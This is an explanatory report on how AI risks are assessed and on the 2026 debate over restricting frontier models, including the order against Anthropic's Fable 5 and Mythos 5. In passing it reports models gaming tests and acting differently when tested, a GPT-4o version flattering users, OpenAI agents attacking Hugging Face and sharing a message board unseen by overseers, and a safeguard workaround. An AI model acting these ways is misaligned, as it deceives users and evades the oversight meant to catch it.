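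Analysts can also update a network with new evidence. If the bank's analysts start with a 30% belief that the two agents share weaknesses in this way, and both fail in the first week, that belief should rise to 96%. The calculation is easy, but someone has to supply the 30% and the "half the time". Jackson and colleagues note that experts often struggle to give well-calibrated figures for such networks, and that large networks are hard to compute. They do not settle how to check the results.

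Their work on improving risk assessment covers cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, which are much the same dangers that companies already name. They exclude job losses and algorithmic bias, although they think some of the same questions of method may arise there.

### Forecasting diffuse effects

Official reports cover a wider range of effects. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues include effects on labour markets and human autonomy among the main risks. They also used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers a more specific picture of possible futures. Frameworks depend most on evidence from testing models before release, but Bengio and colleagues found that this testing had become less reliable, because models more often exploit loopholes in tests and distinguish them from real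 use.

The researchers who met in Singapore considered forecasts of societal effects central to risk assessment but greatly neglected. These effects are hard to trace to one model because they spread through many institutions. The researchers recommended combining usage data, incident reports, trend analysis and studies of real users. As an example of early warning, they cited an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on such dependence.

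They also suggested releasing models in stages, as in clinical trials, starting with a few users and watching for side effects. This could have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI's tests failed to catch a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour. Staged release would work less well for indirect effects. A drug usually affects each patient separately, so a trial on 10,000 people can help predict its effects on a million. But a small trial of an agent that pays bills on the last permitted day would miss the harm to suppliers, because a supplier can cope when one customer in a hundred uses the agent but may go bankrupt when all of them do.

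### Who should judge

One objection to company frameworks is that companies are judging products they sell. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies leaving out practices that a competitor has already promised.

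Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many promised to take important steps only "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who could veto a release. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry.

These scores are a rough guide. SaferAI graded companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and gave credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the scoring, and they apply the standards of much older industries to a young one. The scores also predate OpenAI's 2026 framework. Still, outsiders would find it hard to check a vague promise even if the company kept it.

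Events at OpenAI strengthen the objection. The company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have few ways to settle this dispute, even though it concerns the people responsible for assessing catastrophic risks.

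Companies can reply that nobody else has the data. Anthropic argues that its Institute has access to information that only builders of frontier AI have, such as how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. An outside assessor without access to unreleased models would learn of a dangerous ability only after customers had it. Self-assessment can also lead to decisions that are costly to the company, such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

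The objection and the reply can both be right if outsiders get access. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover secure workspaces, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that these safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation. Both measures would give outsiders more to check, but if assessors can only report their findings, the company still makes the decision.

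Developers' data is also much less useful for assessing indirect effects than for assessing dangerous capabilities, because a developer's logs don't cover its rivals' agents or its customers' hiring. To learn whether a million invoice agents are likely to fail at the same time, assessors would also need banks' payment records, which no developer has.

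## What views on restricting models rest on

A model restriction is any limit on training, releasing, accessing or using a model, whether its developer or a government sets it. Arguments about restrictions rest partly on forecasts of how likely serious harm is and how much a limit would reduce it. They also rest on judgments that no forecast can settle, such as who may impose a risk on whom and which institutions deserve trust.

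### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening.

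Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block its most powerful hacking abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Amazon had found this workaround.

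Anthropic replied that the method unlocked the abilities in only one specific instance, and that it believed the same method would work on other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. It argued that nearly all new releases would stop if the government applied this standard to everybody. The company also objected to the procedure. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and transparent steps.

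The government first let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

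Some observers doubted that the order rested on a judgment of risk. In February, after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the later order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by calling Mythos too dangerous to release widely. Ball also speculated that people who fear human extinction might welcome the order simply because it could slow AI down.

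Restricting a widely deployed model can itself cause a correlated failure. Under the order, every firm whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent on the same evening, unless the firm could switch it to another model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for agents and internal tools that called the two models indirectly.

### Slow down and test before the next step

Anthropic's chief executive supports stricter rules than those the company was then under. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and on what governments require of them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the proposal, lists the five rules that Amodei wants for companies at or near the frontier:

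- a risk assessment whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both training and release
- evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build the next one
- thresholds that stop more capable models unless safety and security have improved to match

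The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it infeasible, wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and believes that developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. So his position depends on a forecast that developers will find and fix most of the dangerous faults with a few months of extra work. His preference that democracies lead rather than authoritarian states is partly a value and partly a forecast of how each would use the technology.

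The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that AI development may at some point be so fast that the world has to pace it (statement reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

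Someone can sign that letter without expecting disaster, because the case for signing depends mainly on how long preparation takes. Suppose that governments need 18 months to set up inspections of data centres, and that a clear warning would come 6 months before the danger. They must start 12 months before anybody knows whether the inspections are needed. If the preparation costs $1 billion and would save $100 billion should a slowdown prove necessary, it is worth doing whenever the probability of needing a slowdown is above 1%.

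OpenAI has also moved towards binding rules. In September 2026, its head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory requirements based on what models can do and endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the company had reconsidered some of the bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. In this case, evidence about models changed a developer's stated position, though lawsuits and public anger may also have contributed.

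### Lines that nobody should cross

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for ruling out one kind of system altogether. Mitchell, Ghosh and their colleagues all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They place AI systems on a scale of five levels and want developers to avoid the fifth. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model chooses which of the developer's tools to use, in what order and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it beyond limits set in advance.

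"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares the benefits and risks of greater autonomy for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an accurate agent more useful, but it also lets errors spread further and gives attackers more ways in. The paper finds many foreseeable harms from handing over all control and no clear benefit. As a precedent, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

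The rule would affect some agents far more than others. An invoice agent that uses only a mailbox, a database and a payment tool is at the fourth level, so a million of them could share a fault without breaking the rule. A coding agent writes and runs new code. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on the limits placed on it, and experienced users of Claude Code often switch off one such limit, its permission requests.

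Mitchell and colleagues forecast that risk rises with autonomy faster than benefit does. They drew on research papers, industry surveys and product marketing from before most of today's agents existed, and they didn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. They also hold that people should always keep some control, even over an AI as capable as a human. To test whether that belief depends on the forecast, one could ask them about an agent that made a tenth as many serious mistakes without supervision as with it. Someone who cared only about safety would let it run unsupervised, so objecting would suggest that they value human control for its own sake.

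The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at AI companies want to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a shared limit on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could raise only after proving that their safeguards work.

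A ban makes sense if loss of control is likely and a few months of testing can't show otherwise. It also requires a forecast that governments could enforce it, including in China. But much of the case depends on who bears the burden of proof. If experts can say only that the risk lies between 0.1% and 20%, whether someone wants to stop or continue will depend on whether they think developers must prove safety or critics must prove danger. The demand for public support is about consent, so a lower estimate of the risk would not remove it.

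### Resilience and open models

Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restrictions depends on their forecast that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Resilience measures, such as holding duplicate payments for a day, work no matter which company's model fails. They also worry that limiting who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies.

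One reason they expect slow progress comes up in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan. A developer of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents has to try them in the real world to discover how they fail. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. If this is right, the need for real-world testing already slows progress without any law. This limit is weakest where an agent can check its own work on a computer within minutes, as in much programming and AI research, and that is where Amodei wants a legal limit. A person could consistently favour resilience for agents that process invoices and a legal speed limit for AI research.

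Supporters of open models want developers to remain free to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. In July 2026 many companies signed a letter supporting this freedom. They attributed decades of innovation to building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign, but Willison notes that the company published its own statement three days later, denying it had ever sought a ban on open weights. Anthropic did ask for action against large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

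OpenAI signed. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, speed and customers' control of their own data rather than on frontier capability, and that they help defenders in cybersecurity. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. These positions are compatible only if models at today's frontier will be harmless by then, or if defenders will have prepared for them. People who value open models because they spread power more widely may accept some additional risk to keep them.

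### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb but the makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but would be twice the revenue of a start-up that brings in $25 million.

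Both Amodei and Lehane would exempt small developers, so the disagreement is partly about whether the exemption would last. As computing gets cheaper, more companies may reach the capability threshold in the law. Safety advocates see a different problem with an exemption, because small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download them and remove the safeguards.

Sacks also makes a forecast when he says that concern about AI "is becoming a panic", as quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If the danger is small, even rules that impose little burden aren't worth having. His suspicion of the companies' motives is a separate matter, because a rule can both protect established firms and reduce risk.

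*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. David Sacks answered that they needed nobody's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The companies usually reply that each of them faces a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison made in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

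Anthropic's own conduct is some evidence that a company can slow down alone. It has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants from everyone, as one would expect if waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. A more suspicious reading is that Anthropic considers 14 days sufficient and wants the longer wait mainly for its rivals.

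### Agreement on forecasts and disagreement on policy

Several people who expect much the same thing from AI disagree about restricting models because they differ over whom to trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and calls a race among unregulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he doesn't want the head of the leading company to set the pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei himself warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares Sacks's fear that the companies will write the rules, and concludes that the government should regulate without leaving the solution to the companies.

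Other disagreements come from forecasts that people seldom state. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect extremely capable AI soon, but Amodei proposes waiting about three months, while the project's *AI 2040* recommends a ten-year delay. They disagree about how long it takes to make such systems safe and whether the US and China could keep an agreement, so comparing their dates for AGI would not explain the difference.

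People with very different forecasts can also support the same limit. Mitchell and colleagues worry largely about errors, privacy breaches and hijacked agents, and campaigners against superintelligence fear extinction, but both want humans to keep control. Even a forecaster who expects AI to change little for twenty years has a reason to accept a 90-day wait, because on that view society loses little by waiting.

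### What a 90-day wait would have to achieve

A break-even calculation shows how these forecasts combine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 90-day wait costs society $2 billion a day in forgone benefits, or $180 billion in total, and might prevent a disaster that would cost $20 trillion. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.9 percentage points ($180 billion ÷ $20 trillion).

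The threshold applies to how much the risk falls, not to its level, so how demanding it is depends on the size of the initial risk.

| Chance of the disaster without a wait | Share of that risk the wait must remove |
|---|---|
| **0.5%** | More than all of it |
| **1%** | 90% |
| **2%** | 45% |
| **5%** | 18% |
| **10%** | 9% |

A person who puts the risk at 0.5% can't justify a 90-day wait for testing on these numbers, however much of the risk the testing removes. Two people who both put the risk at 5% will disagree about the wait if one expects testing to remove a quarter of the risk and the other expects a tenth. Surveys usually measure people's estimates of the risk, but disagreements often depend on how much of it they expect testing to remove.

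The cost is as uncertain as the risk. Amodei's waiting period would restrict a model's use in AI research but leave it available to customers. If that reduced the loss to $200 million a day, the threshold would fall to 0.09 points. But delaying research may also delay the progress that depends on it. Suppose benefits would have grown from $2 billion a day to $10 billion before levelling off. Delaying that growth by 90 days would eventually cost 90 days of benefits at the higher level, or $900 billion, and raise the threshold to 4.5 points.

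### What the calculation leaves out

An economy can recover from losing $20 trillion, which is less than one year of American output, but extinction is permanent. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people and a government valued each life at only $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion and the threshold would be about 0.02 percentage points. Some people conclude that almost any delay is justified. But nobody can tell whether a policy has changed a risk by 0.02 percentage points, so their conclusion rests almost entirely on the size of the loss, not on evidence about the policy.

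Delay can also lead to deaths. LEAP's median forecast of annual deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 is 1.15 million lower under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. If faster AI caused that whole reduction and a delay postponed it by 90 days, about 280,000 more people would die. To prevent as many deaths on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by about 0.035 percentage points.

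Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in that time and acts on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden defect, and that an unrepaired defect has a 20% chance of causing the $20 trillion disaster. If 90 days of testing lead to the repair of half of such defects, the risk falls by 1 percentage point, just above the 0.9 points that would justify the wait. But if the first 30 days are enough to find and repair 40% of such defects, they lower the risk by 0.8 points, well above the 0.3 that would justify them. The remaining 60 days lower it by only 0.2 points, when 0.6 would be needed to justify them. A 30-day wait would be better, so a good argument for waiting doesn't necessarily justify waiting 90 days.

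Some effects of AI agents become clear only through deployment, such as how thousands of firms' agents react to one another. The need to learn about these effects favours a gradual release when the harm is reversible, as with a duplicate payment that a bank can return, but it is a poor argument for releasing a model that might help somebody start an epidemic.

A wait lowers risk less if some developers ignore it. Suppose it would lower the risk by 1.2 points if every developer complied, but developers who ignore it account for a third of that reduction. The reduction is then 0.8 points, which is below the threshold. If a less careful company takes the lead as a result and adds 0.3 points of risk, the reduction falls to 0.5 points. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, one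 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and half of that lead, and Amodei wants a wait before every major step. This is why he also asks for tighter export controls and coordination with China.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. AI companies, their investors and their customers would bear much of the $180 billion, while the $20 trillion would fall on everybody, including people who never used an agent. A bookkeeper who expects to lose her job to the next model may see a delay as a benefit, and a patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover may think 90 days is too long. Both could agree that the 0.9 points was calculated correctly and still reject it as a basis for policy.

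### Marginal risk and the lag of open models

Anthropic's main defence in June was about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already allow. Suppose 1,000 criminals would use Fable 5 to find software flaws, and 900 of them could do the same with GPT-5.5. Withdrawing Fable 5 would stop at most 100 of them, and it would also take the model away from everyone using it to repair flaws.

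The defence is reasonable for a decision about one product, but it fails when every company uses it. If ten models offer the same dangerous ability, each adds almost nothing to the other nine, so nobody has a reason to withdraw one, even if the ten together do great damage. Governments can avoid this by applying one standard to all ten. Anthropic's complaint that only its models faced controls therefore supports controls on every company's models at least as well as it supports having no controls.

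Marginal risk also shrinks with time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If such lags persist, keeping a closed model off the market prevents the harm it would add for a few months, until anyone can download a similar model. The value of the restriction then depends mainly on what defenders can do in those months.

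If a company delayed a release by 90 days, an open model might catch up before the launch. But open developers might also fall further behind if they could no longer learn from the closed model's outputs. The lag of open models behind closed ones is also measured from closed models on public sale, rather than unreleased ones.

A short lag only partly supports the case for open models. Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if closed models of the same ability are already easy to misuse, but nobody can take the weights back. The government could halt access to Fable 5 within hours, and restore it 18 days later, only because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the weights had been public, the order would have had no practical effect on people who had already downloaded them.

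### Whether warnings come in time

People who would rather wait for clear evidence of danger are counting on a warning that comes early, that somebody notices, and that governments act on. Events in 2026 partly test this assumption, because warnings of some kind came before any catastrophe. Anthropic disclosed Mythos's hacking abilities on 7 April and called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI on 4 June, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July.

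Noticing the warning signs was harder. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi points out that OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only after the attack. A policy of restricting models when warning signs appear would have taken effect months late, because OpenAI had the evidence but hadn't seen it.

Companies responded within weeks by changing their practices, and on 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December, 134 days after OpenAI's disclosure. At the growth rate METR measured, the length of task that agents can complete more than doubles in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

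The June order complicates that comparison, since officials shut down the most capable public model in a single evening. Governments can evidently act fast when an existing power fits the case. Both Anthropic and several of its critics say they want laws that specify when to use such powers and what evidence to require, but governments are slow to pass them. Without such laws, an official who must act overnight under an export law has no agreed test of danger to apply, and may restrict the wrong model or act for the wrong reasons. This weakens the argument a sceptic of new rules could make, that the existing powers are enough because they work quickly.

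### Forecasting restrictions

LEAP asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also said 50% by 2030. The expert figures imply a one-in-three chance of a restriction by 2030 if none has happened by 2028.

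The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the order against Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order didn't count because the question concerned the initial release of models, and both models were already on the market. The ruling follows the question's wording, but an order after launch can still harm users, such as a firm that loses the agent handling its invoices. A forecaster could therefore get the question right and still miss the event readers would most want to know about.

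Panellists who expected an early restriction argued that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that models already had dangerous capabilities, and they cited the European Commission's new powers from August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. The June order fits this view of regulation well, since officials acted on a model already in use.

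The forecast describes what governments will do, so people who want restrictions and people who dread them can both put the probability at 50%. It may also be out of date, since Stanton reports that Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could still resist a bill.
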